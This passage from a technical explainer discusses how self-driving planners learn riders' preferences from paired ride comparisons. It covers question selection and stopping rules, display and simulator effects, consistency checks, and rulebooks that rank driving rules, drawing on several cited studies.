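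Bıyık and Sadigh also had ten people answer 150 driving questions each, chosen by successive elimination. About 70 were enough to produce safe and sensible driving in their test scenario, where the car's speed was fixed and the program controlled only the steering. Most people's weights were again very similar, but two participants differed on collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The second mistook some collisions for near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The program was less certain of these two people's weights, but it learned from their answers in the same way, so a program that chooses questions efficiently can still learn a trade-off that no company could put on the road.

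### Starting from recorded drivers

Questions take the most time in a real car, where the rider has to sit through both rides. Theiner and colleagues designed their 2025 study for this setting. It uses preferential Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the planner settings a rider likes best without trying to learn the rider's opinion of every possible ride. A Gaussian process estimates how much the rider would like each setting, and the program then proposes the pair of settings for which the better of the two has the highest expected score.

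This rule leads the program to try uncertain settings that might turn out well. Suppose the current favourite scores 5. Comparing it with a setting that is certain to score 4.5 is pointless, since the better of the two will still score 5. A setting that is equally likely to score 1 or 7 raises the expected score of the better one to 6. But half the time, the rider has to sit through a ride that scores 1.

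The planner in the study weighed travel time against five comfort features: acceleration, braking, sideways acceleration, and jerk in each direction. Theiner and colleagues found that with more than three settings to tune, the ordinary method needed an impractical number of rides. They therefore gave the program some answers in advance:

1. They recorded 22 laps of a 2.4 km test track by several advanced drivers, who had instructions to drive either comfortably or quickly. The laps showed five driving styles.
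2. From four of the styles they built a statistical model of how people drive each part of the track. This model served as the virtual decision maker, which prefers whichever ride looks more like human driving.
3. They simulated five values of each of the five weights, or 3,125 settings, which can form about 4.9 million pairs.
4. They kept only the 243 pairs in which the virtual decision maker's preference was strongest, and gave these answers to the program before the first real question.
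5. They told the program to treat these answers as much noisier than the passenger's, so that the passenger would win any disagreement.

Keeping only the clearest pairs helps rule out settings that almost nobody would like, without tying the search to the virtual decision maker's favourite.

The fifth driving style stood in for the passenger. In one run, the ordinary method took about 60 questions to find a setting as good as the one the informed method proposed in its first question. On the track, those 60 questions would have meant 120 laps, or 288 km. The ordinary method settled after about 70 questions, but on a worse setting. The informed method did consistently better over five runs of each, and mostly avoided excessive speeds, needlessly slow corners and uncomfortable combinations of braking and cornering.

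Much of this advantage probably comes from how the passenger was simulated. The simulated passenger and the virtual decision maker both scored rides by how closely they resembled human driving recorded on the same track. If a real passenger wants a gentler ride than any of the recorded drivers produced, as people often did in the studies of copied driving, the first proposal will suit them less well. Avoiding unpleasant extremes is a more dependable benefit, since few passengers want them.

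A follow-up by Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, lets the program work out how far to trust the simulation. One version assumes that

$$\text{rider's score} = \rho \times \text{simulated score} + \text{correction}$$

and estimates both $\rho$ and the correction from the data. If the rider's answers follow the simulated scores, $\rho$ is large and a few questions are enough. If they don't, $\rho$ shrinks and the correction has to be learned from the rider. The researchers report that combining the two kinds of data significantly reduced the number of experiments needed with a person.

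### When another question isn't worth asking

The simplest way to end a session is to fix the number of questions in advance, but a decisive rider then answers too many and an erratic one too few. In their 2019 study, Bıyık and colleagues put a price on each question, in bits, to represent the rider's effort. The program asks the question with the highest information gain after subtracting the price, and stops when even that result is negative:

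$$\max_{Q}\,\left[\,I(Q) - c(Q)\,\right] < 0$$

Here $I(Q)$ is the information gain of question $Q$ and $c(Q)$ is the effort of answering it. They prove that this is the best time to stop if the aim is to maximise information minus effort. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that on average a question yields no more information after other questions have been answered than it would have before. So if the best question isn't worth the effort now, a longer series of questions isn't worth its total effort either.

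Suppose a question must provide at least 0.1 bits of expected information to be worth asking, and the rider in the three-rider example has picked B twice from the original pair. The probability that the rider is gap-first is now 65%. Repeating the pair would provide only 0.09 bits, but the stronger contrast in the table would provide 0.19, so the program shows that pair. The rider again picks the slower ride with more room. Showing this pair again would provide 0.11 bits, just enough to justify it. If the rider gives the same answer, another repeat would provide only 0.07 bits. No other question in the pool is better, so the program stops after four answers, with an 87% probability that the rider is gap-first.

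The penalty for asking can vary from question to question. Bıyık and colleagues tried a penalty that is lower when the two rides differ much more in one feature than in any other, because such pairs may be easier to interpret. To set its general level, they simulated 100 riders, found the level that would have ended each session once the weights had stopped improving, and applied the average to 100 new simulated riders. The new sessions ended at nearly the best time on all the simulated tasks. The researchers didn't test the stopping rule with people, who may find later questions more tiring than earlier ones.

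Bits are also an awkward unit for deciding when to stop asking questions. It can help to calculate how much a perfect answer would improve the ride. In the lorry example, after one recorded overtake and one comparison, the probabilities were 52% for the cautious weights, 32% for the moderate ones and 16% for the hurried ones. The wide-gap overtake then has the best average score, even though the most probable rider would rather wait. Choosing it would lose a cautious rider 5 points, a moderate one nothing and a hurried one 6, for an average loss of about 3.6 points. Each point is equivalent to one km/h of average speed, so further questions about this manoeuvre could gain the rider at most the equivalent of 3.6 km/h on average. If the same ride scores best under every plausible set of weights, further questions about that manoeuvre have no value, however uncertain the weights are.

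An assistance system can also ask questions during driving. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) used a threshold to control how often the program asked for help on a crowded simulated highway. Varying the threshold showed how much each level of questioning improved performance, although a program stood in for the human expert. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses no questions. Instead, the program compares the passenger's average emotion score on two rides and assumes that they prefer the ride with the higher score. This requires no effort from the passenger, but the passengers were simulated, and a real one may be unhappy for reasons unrelated to the driving.

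### Signs that a session is going wrong

The stopping rule assumes that the response model is right, so engineers need independent checks. One is to compare the total information the program predicted it would gain from each question with the actual fall in uncertainty about the rider's preferences. In the three-rider example, the program predicts a gain of 0.17 bits from the first question, and the answer "B" reduces uncertainty by 0.14 bits. Small differences like this should cancel out over a session. If the program predicted 3 bits from 20 questions and uncertainty fell by only 1 bit, the rider is probably not answering as the model assumes.

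Active querying picks questions whose answers are hard to predict, so the share of answers the program predicts correctly is a poor check of how well it is learning. The program may be learning well even if that share is close to 50%. A fairer test is to mix in a few pairs of rides chosen beforehand, leave the person's answers to them out of the learning, and see how well the program predicts those answers.

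| What the engineers notice | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The rider often can't tell the two rides apart | The program uses volume removal, or the assumed $\beta$ is too high | Switch to information gain, or estimate $\beta$ again from repeated pairs |
| The rider picks the left-hand ride nine times out of ten, although the program shuffles the sides | Boredom or tiredness | End the session and discard the last stretch of answers |
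| Both rides look absurd or reckless | The pool contains rides that are best under no plausible weights | Rebuild the pool from plausible weights |
| Several questions in a row look almost the same | The batch method isn't spreading the questions out, or the pool is too small | Remove near-duplicates, or add new traffic situations |
| The program stops early, but the rider dislikes the resulting ride | The price per question is too high, or a feature is missing | Lower the price first, and review the features if more answers don't help |

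## Showing the choices so that the answers mean something

The response model assumes that a rider compares two rides on the features that differ between them, but a rider can only compare features they can notice in the display. If a program uses two overhead animations to learn about jerk, the rider will choose based on something else, and the program will still treat the answer as evidence about jerk.

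### What a rider can perceive in each display

| Display | What a rider can judge | What is missing or distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead animation | The route, the lane, and the gaps on every side | All forces, most of the sense of speed, and small differences in lane position |
| Windscreen video | The gap ahead, the timing of a manoeuvre, the weather | All forces, and most of what happens beside and behind the car |
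| Fixed simulator | As in a video, with a better sense of speed and lane position from the wider view | Braking, acceleration and cornering forces |
| Moving simulator | As in a fixed simulator, plus the start of braking or steering and some of the jerk | Full-strength and long-lasting forces |
| Test track | Real forces, speeds and distances | Dense or unpredictable traffic, and anything too dangerous to stage |

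Gaps between cars look different from above than they do from a passenger's seat. An overhead view that fits 500 metres of road onto a 15-centimetre phone screen shrinks a 15-metre difference in gap to 4.5 millimetres, and a 30-centimetre difference in lane position to less than a tenth of a millimetre. In the seat, a rider judges distance partly by apparent size. At 100 km/h, a car 1.8 metres wide spans about 3.1 degrees of the rider's view when it is 1.2 seconds ahead and 1.9 degrees when it is 2 seconds ahead. The overhead view also shows the gap behind, which a passenger facing forwards would hardly notice, as clearly as the gap ahead.

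Neither kind of screen lets the rider feel the car brake. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, had 2,164 people watch short motorway videos and rate the risk in each from 0 to 10. In scenes where the car ahead braked hard, the following distance strongly affected the ratings (an effect size of 0.321 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the strength of the braking made almost no difference (0.006). Distance may matter more to perceived risk, or the researchers may have varied it over a wider range, but the result is also consistent with a screen conveying distance better than braking. The researchers warn that the viewpoint and the shape of the display may shift ratings, so they put more weight on comparisons between moments than on absolute levels.

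A fixed simulator, like the one in the 2017 study of defensive styles, fills more of the rider's view, but the rider still doesn't feel the car's forces. In Scherer, Dettmann and colleagues' *How the driver wants to be driven*, 40 people rode in a fixed simulator and then described what had affected their comfort. The distance ahead came up in 87.5% of the interviews and braking in 77.5%. Riders can evidently see that a car brakes late, but they can't feel how hard it brakes. The researchers therefore tested one manoeuvre, braking to a halt and pulling away again, with 20 people in a real car on a test track.

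Moving simulators supply some of the missing forces, but at reduced strength because the platform has limited room to move. Full strength isn't always more realistic, because people tend to underestimate speed on a screen, and a physically correct sideways push can then feel too strong. Motion also makes some people ill, which led ten participants to drop out of Haselberger's study of rural bends.

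### Votes on seven overhead views

How an overhead view is drawn can affect the answers. Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, turned sensor recordings into overhead maps, each with two possible paths for the car. They showed 21 people seven pairs of paths as short side-by-side videos and asked which path was preferable. They also ranked the paths by a simple rule that puts avoiding collisions and walkways first, then ending close to the target, then keeping the path short. Of 146 votes, 124 (84.9%) matched the rule.

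| What differed between the two paths | Votes for the path the rule ranked higher |
|---|---|
| One hits a car | 21 of 21 |
| One drives over a walkway | 21 of 21 |
| One is longer | 19 of 21 |
| One stops short of the target | 15 of 21 |
| Both miss the target, one by more | 15 of 21 |
| One hits a pedestrian | 20 of 21 |
| One hits a cyclist | 13 of 20 |

Everyone rejected the obvious collision with a car. The two 15–6 splits are harder to interpret. In one, reaching the target required a lane change, and six people chose the straighter path that stopped a little short. In the other, six chose the path that initially made more progress straight ahead, although it ended about twice as far from the target. Pohl and colleagues suggest that people value directness and simple manoeuvres, which the rule ignores. But a straight path is also easier to follow on a small moving map, and some viewers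 may have misjudged the remaining distance. Showing the same pairs from the driver's seat would help to distinguish a preference for simple driving from a preference for paths that are easy to follow on the map.

Seven of the 20 people who answered the cyclist question chose the path that hit the cyclist. That path was also longer, so efficiency doesn't explain their choice. Pohl and colleagues think the cyclist was probably hard to see, which is plausible given how people voted on the car and the pedestrian.

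A learning program can't detect whether riders noticed a collision. Suppose it applies the logistic model to the pooled votes, with $\beta$ at 1 and path length left out. Twenty votes to one against hitting the pedestrian imply a difference of $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ points, and thirteen to seven against hitting the cyclist imply $\ln(13/7) \approx 0.6$. The program would rate hitting a cyclist as a fifth as bad as hitting a pedestrian, even though the gap may come from the size of the symbols. Engineers can draw vulnerable road users larger than life. They can also ask riders afterwards whether either car hit anything, since the choice of a rider who missed the collision doesn't show what that rider wants.

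The overall agreement of 84.9% is also less informative than it looks. All the other road users stood still, and the paths had no speeds or braking. People accepted longer paths to avoid the pedestrian and the walkway, but no pair made them choose between safety and getting closer to the target, so a rule that puts the target first and safety second matches the same 124 votes.

### How well judgements carry over to a real car

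Wei, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development*, had 22 professional drivers test two lane assistants in a real car and then in a moving simulator running the same software. One assistant steers the car back when it drifts out of its lane, and the other keeps it near the centre. Taken together, the ratings did not differ significantly between the car and the simulator (p = 0.17), and the average effect of the setting was very small (0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1).

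Some individual ratings differed between the simulator and the car. In the simulator, the corrections at the lane edge felt weaker and were easier to override, and the lane-centring system seemed more consistent. Drivers also tended to feel less sideways jerk there, perhaps because the simulator reproduced only 75% of sideways acceleration and smoothed out some of the motion, though this difference was not statistically significant. Even where ratings differed significantly, a driver who gave a high rating in the car tended to give a high one in the simulator.

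Another result from the same study is more worrying for learning weights. In the simulator, how far the car strayed over the line accounted for 42% of the variation in how safe the edge-of-lane system felt, but in the real car it accounted for none. Average ratings can therefore agree even when riders base them on different features, and weights learned in the simulator would then be wrong for the road. This is one result among many from only 22 drivers, so it needs repeating. So does the general agreement between simulator and car, because everyone tried the car first and may have remembered their ratings, and a small study can easily miss a real difference.

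Trust ratings from a simulator don't fully match those from real traffic either. *Real autonomous driving from a passenger's perspective* (2019) compared passengers in both settings, with either a person or the car driving. In the simulator, passengers reported less trust when they believed the car was driving itself. In real traffic, their ratings depended less on who was driving. But they looked at the road and steering wheel more often when the car was in control, so someone who says they trust the car may still be watching it closely.

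These experiments collected ratings rather than choices between the same two rides in both settings, so a company can't use them to estimate how many answers given on a screen would change in the car. The company could measure this by showing a few riders ten pairs of rides on a screen and again on a track. It would also need to know how often riders repeat their own answers when they see the same pairs twice on the screen. If they do so 82% of the time, 80% agreement between screen and track is about as good as the company could expect.

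### Trust and the first few rides

A rider's answers may also change as they get used to being driven. In a simulator study, Sajednia, Akash and colleagues (2022) found that trust plays an important role in which driving style people prefer and whether they take over the driving (*Investigating Users’ Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*).

Much of the change seems to come early. In *The first impression counts* (2019), 20 younger and 20 older drivers rated their trust before riding in a simulated self-driving car and after each of two rides. Their trust rose after the first ride and then stayed level. When the younger drivers later rode in a real car on a test track, their trust did not fall, even though they hadn't practiced in between. So a practice ride before the first question seems worth the time. But two rides are not many, and preferences could still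 change even if trust stays level. The company could repeat a few of the original pairs after a few weeks of real use to see whether the answers have moved in one direction.

Longer studies in real traffic don't need a finished self-driving car. *Long-Term User Acceptance and Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Zerbe, 2021) describes a motorway study of how trust develops, in which a hidden second driver stood in for the automation at speeds of up to 130 km/h. The same method could let people experience two driving styles with real forces and traffic, although a human driver can't repeat a ride exactly.

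### Building the two rides

Both rides start from the same situation, but after that the other cars must react to the rider's car. Suppose the rider's car pulls out at 95 km/h, 20 metres in front of a car doing 110. If the simulator replays a recording of that car, the recorded car will hit the rider's car in about five seconds, whereas a real driver would lift off the accelerator. Riders would then learn that small-gap overtakes end in crashes, or that they are harmless if the simulated traffic always makes room. If the simulator randomly varies how other drivers behave, it should use the same variation in both rides so that neither car is luckier.

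The end of the clip needs as much care as the start. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) used real videos of minor accidents. Viewers gave the scenes an average risk rating of 4.01 when the videos stopped 0.4 seconds before the accident, and 4.61 when the same videos played to the end. This is further evidence for letting a manoeuvre finish before the clip ends.

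The question must also specify what to judge. He and colleagues asked people about the most dangerous moment in each six-second clip, and their analysis suggests that clips with similar ratings can differ in how long the sense of risk lasts. Someone choosing a car for a daily commute should be told to judge the whole ride, because people asked for an overall judgement tend to remember the worst moment and neglect how long it lasted.

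Scenes should vary in weather, road and traffic. Haselberger's team found that weather and oncoming traffic substantially changed how comfortable people felt in the simulated car. Weather also affects some drivers' behaviour more than others', according to a literature review in Haselberger, Stuhr and colleagues' *Situation Awareness for Driver-Centric Driving Style Adaptation* (2024). Weights learned on a dry, empty motorway may therefore be wrong in the rain, and by a different amount for each rider. Two kinds of weather, three kinds of road and two levels of urgency make 12 combinations. A session of 24 questions covers each combination only twice, which is too little to learn separate weights for each one from a single rider. Pooling answers from many riders can still show which conditions matter enough to need separate weights.

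A clip doesn't show how urgent the journey is, or how much time a faster ride would save. Driving at 95 km/h instead of 80 saves about 71 seconds over 10 km, but in a 20-second clip it only puts the car 83 metres further on. The program should therefore tell the rider how much time matters, for example "You are a minute late for your train" or "You have plenty of time". It must use the same wording for both rides and store it with the answer. Otherwise, a rider who prefers bold driving when late and patient driving when early will look inconsistent.

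Even when participants are told what is at stake in a simulated ride, the stakes are imaginary. A participant in *Driving Style: How Should an Automated Vehicle Behave?* noticed that the car had not stopped at a junction. They accepted this because they knew nothing was coming, but said they wouldn't feel safe if it happened in real life. Answers that favour risky driving in a simulation therefore need to be checked in a real car, under low-risk conditions, before anyone acts on them.

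### Checking the answers

The program can easily shuffle the order of the questions, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same kind of scene, and choose at random which ride appears on the left. A factual question such as "Which car changed lanes?" is a safer attention check than a pair of rides with a supposedly correct choice, because an attentive rider with unusual tastes might prefer the other ride.

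The same concern applies to excluding participants. He and colleagues removed people who finished implausibly fast, which makes sense in any study. They also removed sets of ratings that rose and fell differently from the group's, which is reasonable for studying typical perceptions. In a session meant to learn what one person wants, this second filter could discard the riders who differ from the average. It is better to compare a rider's answers with their own earlier ones.

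Repeated pairs make it possible to check whether a rider answers consistently. About half of the repeats should be mirrored, with left and right swapped, because a bored rider who always presses the left-hand button will choose the same ride in every ordinary repeat but the opposite ride in every mirrored one.

Suppose a rider reverses 3 of 10 repeated pairs, with no tendency towards either side. If they pick the ride they prefer with the same probability $p$ each time and don't remember their earlier answers, they agree with themselves when they pick it twice or miss it twice:

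$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.4}}{2} \approx 0.82$$

So the rider picks their real favourite about 82% of the time. Under the logistic model, $\beta$ times the score difference is then $\ln(0.82/0.18) \approx 1.5$. If the rides in these pairs are typically one point apart, $\beta$ is about 1.5.

A program that assumed a $\beta$ of 5 would predict almost no reversals, with three or more in ten happening less than once in 3,000 sessions. After the correction, the answer "B" in the three-rider example multiplies the odds of gap-first against speed-first by 5.6 instead of 245. The program should recalculate the posterior from all the answers so far and plan to ask more questions.

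But ten repeats give only a rough estimate. Three reversals could come from a rider who picks their favourite 97% of the time or from one who is guessing, so $\beta$ could be anywhere from 0 to about 3.3. It therefore makes sense to start from the typical value for other riders and use the repeats to adjust it. Engineers should also look at which pairs the rider reversed. The model predicts reversals between rides with nearly equal scores. If the rider reverses pairs with very different scores, they may have missed something on the screen or changed their mind during the session.

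Long sessions make these problems worse. Online participants in He and colleagues' study each gave about 65 usable ratings, for roughly six and a half minutes of video. Scherer's simulator participants attended two sessions of about two hours, which is feasible for a paid study but not for a new taxi customer. If each comparison has two 15-second clips and five seconds to choose, 20 new pairs and 10 repeats take 17.5 minutes. The repeats take a third of that time, so a company might ask only a sample of customers for them and use the result to set the starting $\beta$ for everyone else.

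## Asking about speeding and other rule-breaking

When a rider picks a ride that breaks a traffic rule, the choice alone doesn't show why they accepted the violation. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes two real cars that left their lanes. A scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car in Austin, and the car swerved into the next lane, almost crossing into oncoming traffic. A Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to get round a large puddle, which made the ride more comfortable. A feature that counts seconds outside the lane wouldn't distinguish between these reasons for leaving it, but a rider could easily approve of the first and object to the second.

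The reward function in the lorry example has this weakness because it subtracts the same number of points for every second above the speed limit, whether the car is escaping a hazard, keeping up with speeding traffic, or saving its passenger time. A rider who accepts speeding for one of these reasons may reject it for the others.

### Two questions that separate the reasons

Suppose the limit on a motorway is 110 km/h, and the program shows two versions of a 30-second ride, one at 110 and one at 118. In the first question the surrounding traffic is doing 118, and in the second the road is empty. The speeds and the time over the limit are the same in both.

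Three imaginary riders would all want the car to swerve round the fallen scooter rider, and each subtracts 0.1 points for every second over the limit, so the faster ride loses 3 points. The first would break a rule only to avoid a hazard and gives just 1 point for the extra 8 km/h. The second also gives 1 point for it but dislikes moving at a different speed from the traffic, and subtracts half a point for each km/h of difference. The third doesn't mind the difference and gives 5 points for the extra speed.

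| Rider accepts rule-breaking | Score of 118 minus 110, in traffic | Chance of picking 118 | Score of 118 minus 110, empty road | Chance of picking 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only to avoid hazards | −2 | 12% | −2 | 12% |
| Also to keep up with traffic | +2 | 88% | −2 | 12% |
| Also to save time | +2 | 88% | +2 | 88% |

Suppose the program starts by treating the three types as equally likely. If a rider then picks 118 in traffic and 110 on the empty road, the program gives the second type a probability of 79% and the others about 11% each.

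A program that measures only speed and time over the limit can't learn this. The rides differ by the same amounts on those measures in both questions, so the two answers cancel out and the rider seems not to care about speeding. If the questions covered only busy roads, the program would infer that the rider likes speeding, and the planner would drive at 118 on an empty motorway at night. All three riders have the same weight on speeding, so the program needs a feature that measures the difference from surrounding traffic, and questions in which that difference varies.

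In the busy-road question, the slower car should be in the slow lane, with the same gap ahead as in the faster ride. If it sits in the overtaking lane with a queue behind it, a rider may pick 118 just to stop being in the way. The program should also tell the rider who would be penalised for speeding, since someone may accept 118 from a taxi company but refuse it in a car where the fine and licence points would be theirs.

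### Rules, violation scores and priorities

Whether to cross a line to avoid a crash is a poor subject for comparison queries, because the right answer doesn't depend on who is in the car. Engineers can write such answers down in advance as a rulebook, a set of driving rules with a priority order for resolving conflicts between them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed the idea for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*.

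Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives a trajectory a violation score. A score of zero means the car kept the rule, and a higher score means a worse violation. The score takes into account the movements of everyone in the scene, because whether the car hit someone depends on where that person went.

The choice of score matters once the car has to break the rule. Censi and colleagues use a 45 km/h speed limit as an example. If any speeding scores 1, a car that has to exceed the limit gets the same score whether it does so by a little or a lot. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. Suppose ride A spends 10 seconds above the limit and peaks at 50 km/h, while ride B spends 4 seconds above it and peaks at 60 km/h. Lower scores are better, so ride B wins on time alone (4 against 10), but ride A wins when time is multiplied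 by the largest excess (10 × 5 = 50 against 4 × 15 = 60).

The priorities then determine how to compare two trajectories. Writing $r(x)$ for the amount by which trajectory $x$ violates rule $r$, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some higher-priority rule } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

A trajectory may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. When the rules form a single list, this means comparing two trajectories on the top rule and moving down the list only to break ties.

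### A blocked lane and a double line

In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, an obstacle blocks the lane and the car is going too fast to stop. It can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or cross a double solid line into an empty lane. The rule against collisions outranks the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses.

Some invented numbers show what the order does and doesn't permit. The car is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs about 16 metres to stop. If the obstacle appears 12 metres ahead, braking will slow the car only to about 25 km/h by the time it gets there. If the obstacle appears 40 metres ahead, the car can stop comfortably and wait a minute for the lane to clear.

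| Obstacle appears at | Trajectory | Impact speed (km/h) | Seconds across the double line | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | Brake in lane | 25 | 0 | 60 |
| 12 m | Cross the line | **0** | 3 | 2 |
| 40 m | Stop and wait | 0 | **0** | 60 |
| 40 m | Cross the line | 0 | 3 | 2 |

At 12 metres, crossing the line does better on the top rule, so the program doesn't check the other columns. At 40 metres, neither trajectory hits anything, so the line rule decides and the car waits. Adding a rule against delay changes nothing if it ranks below the line rule. If it ranks above, the car crosses in both cases. The order of the lower two rules therefore determines whether the car may cross the line for convenience, but doesn't affect what it does in the emergency.

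A weighted sum of violations can't guarantee that the car puts the higher-ranked rule first. Suppose the car gets 10 penalty points for each km/h of impact and 20 for each second across the line, and takes the option with fewer points. Crossing the line for three seconds adds 60 points and hitting the obstacle at 25 km/h adds 250, so the car crosses. But hitting the obstacle at 5 km/h adds only 50, so the car hits it. Weights can reproduce a strict order if each rule is simply kept or broken. Chang and colleagues measure how badly a car has done overall by giving each rule a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules below it. With four rules in a strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule is worse than breaking the other three together. When violations vary in size, however, a small violation of the top rule can add fewer points than a large violation of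 a lower one.

A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car passes a stationary vehicle. The car crosses the lane boundary to leave room if clearance outranks lane keeping, but passes closely within its lane if lane keeping ranks higher. Engineers can rank these two rules later, and a rider's answers are a natural way to decide the order. The collision rule stays above both, whatever the rider says. Making a planner follow such an order while it learns from answers is a separate technical problem.

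Some priorities are much harder to settle. Censi and colleagues simulated two oncoming vehicles appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and couldn't stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic, which avoided blame but made the impact faster. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set priorities about safety and liability after public debate. Their reasoning seems to rule out letting passengers choose them too.

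Rulebooks can also help judge afterwards whether a violation was necessary. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that first searches for a way to drive that keeps every rule. If it can't find one, it relaxes the rules, starting with the least important, and keeps the violations as small as it can. Given a recorded trajectory, it searches for an alternative that would have violated the rules less, given their priorities, and fails the recording if it finds one. The car that crossed the line at 12 metres would pass, but the one that crossed at 40 metres would fail if the line rule outranked delay.

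### Whether people's judgements follow a fixed order

A rulebook written by experts may not match what other people consider good driving. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested such a rulebook against people's choices between driving videos. They created 92 traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them. Sixty-five people, recruited online, watched pairs of videos of the same scenario and picked the one with the more reasonable driving. Participants needed more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and had to pass a test of easy pairs. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

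The question was about reasonable driving, and a person may think it reasonable to keep to the speed limit but still want their own taxi to hurry. The answers are therefore better evidence of what society might accept than of any rider's weights.

Helou and colleagues scored every ride on 14 rules. Rules against hitting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users ranked highest, followed by rules against hitting vehicles. The speed limit was near the bottom and was not ranked above or below the rule on distance to the car in front. The experts wrote this rulebook without seeing the participants' answers. The rides broke four rules on average, and only about 4% broke none.

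The researchers used all the answers to estimate a score for each ride and took the higher-scoring ride in each pair as the group's choice. The rulebook predicted 78.9% of these choices on the pairs it could rank. It couldn't rank 118 pairs, mostly because it set no order between the deciding rules, so the researchers trained a small decision tree on the data for those pairs.

| Method | Share of the group's choices predicted | On the most disputed pairs | On the pairs with most agreement |
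|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook plus decision tree | 78.4% | 57% | 87% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54% | 90% |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 61% | 93% |

The logistic regression used the same weighted sum and logistic formula as the response model, with violation scores as the features and one set of weights for everyone. It did about as well as the rulebook. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did a little better but is much harder to explain.

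The annotators disagreed with one another, so none of these figures should be judged against 100%. The median annotator matched the group's choice 84.1% of the time, which is slightly inflated because each person's answers also counted towards the group's scores. About three-quarters of the annotators still matched the group more often than the rulebook with its decision tree did. In 763 of the pairs, more than 90% of the answers favoured the same ride, but in 180 the split was no wider than 60 to 40. For those 180 pairs, even a perfect model of the average person would wrongly predict many individuals' choices.

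Methods with similar overall accuracy can differ in important ways that a company would miss if it checked only the percentage of correct predictions. In one pair, one ride hit a vehicle and the other hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Twenty-nine of 34 annotators preferred the ride that hit the vehicle, and the rulebook also ranked it higher. Logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the ride that hit the vulnerable road user higher, although about 14% of the pairs available to train them involved a collision.

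The strict order also led to mistakes. In another pair, one ride strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road and the other passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. Staying on the correct side had the higher priority, so the close pass ranked higher under the rulebook, but all 14 annotators chose the ride that strayed. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule below some threshold and learning the threshold from data. That seems sensible for lane positions, but for collisions it would bring back the problem of the 5 km/h bump.

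The answers also showed that some rules measured the wrong thing. Under the rulebook, a slow ride past a pedestrian was a worse violation than a much faster one, but 33 of 34 annotators preferred the slow ride. The researchers concluded that the clearance rule should depend more strongly on speed. This is a good use for comparisons because people's answers improve how the program measures pedestrian safety without changing the priority given to it.

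The videos showed only sunny weather in two simple environments, without cyclists, traffic lights or stop signs, and the other road users didn't react to the car. Collisions weren't always clearly visible. Helou and colleagues also note that people find it hard to judge speed and comfort from a simulation, so the data are weakest on the speed limit, the rule that riders most often want to break.

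### Changing the order to suit the situation

Chang and colleagues tested a different rulebook on the same 92 scenarios. It groups the rules so that engineers can reorder a few groups instead of many separate rules. The top group contains the rules against collisions. The groups below it cover, in order, keeping to the road and the correct side, keeping a safe distance from others, behaving predictably, and further precautions. The researchers chose this single order without fitting it to the data, and it predicted 80.9% of the participant group's choices.

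They then used a program to search for the best order in each scenario, keeping the top group first. Accuracy rose to 85.1% when only neighbouring groups could swap places and to 86.0% when any two could. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The fixed order favoured changing lanes to keep clear of them, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. The fitted order put predictable driving above clearance. Chang and colleagues suggest that it matters who caused the violation, since here the pedestrians had approached the car.

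The right priorities may plausibly depend on the situation, but the size of the improvement is weak evidence that they do. The program chose each scenario's order using answers about that scenario, and the paper describes no test on answers the program hadn't used. The 1,682 pairs cover 92 scenarios, which is about 18 pairs per scenario. The four movable groups can form 24 orders, and the best of 24 will often beat a fixed one by luck. The gain of five percentage points comes to about 84 pairs, fewer than one per scenario. A fairer test would fit an order to some busy junctions and check its predictions on others.

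The results depend on how each rule is defined as well as on its priority. Chang and colleagues' standard rule counts a car as on the wrong side if any part of it crosses over. When they counted only the car's centre, the rulebook's ranking changed in 69 pairs and its accuracy fell by two percentage points.

Neither paper provides evidence about breaking rules to save time. Helou and colleagues' 14 rules don't include making progress, and Chang and colleagues left their progress and comfort rules out of this test because of limitations in the data. Chang and colleagues argue that the omission did no harm because those rules have the lowest priority. But a hurried rider would dispute that priority, and the comparisons can't show how many people would agree with the rider.

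### Tesla's speed profiles

Drivers can already buy a car that lets them choose a driving style that may break the speed limit. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes, has speed profiles that include Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. When Tesla introduced Mad Max in October 2025, it said in the release notes that the profile would drive faster and change lanes more often than Hurry.

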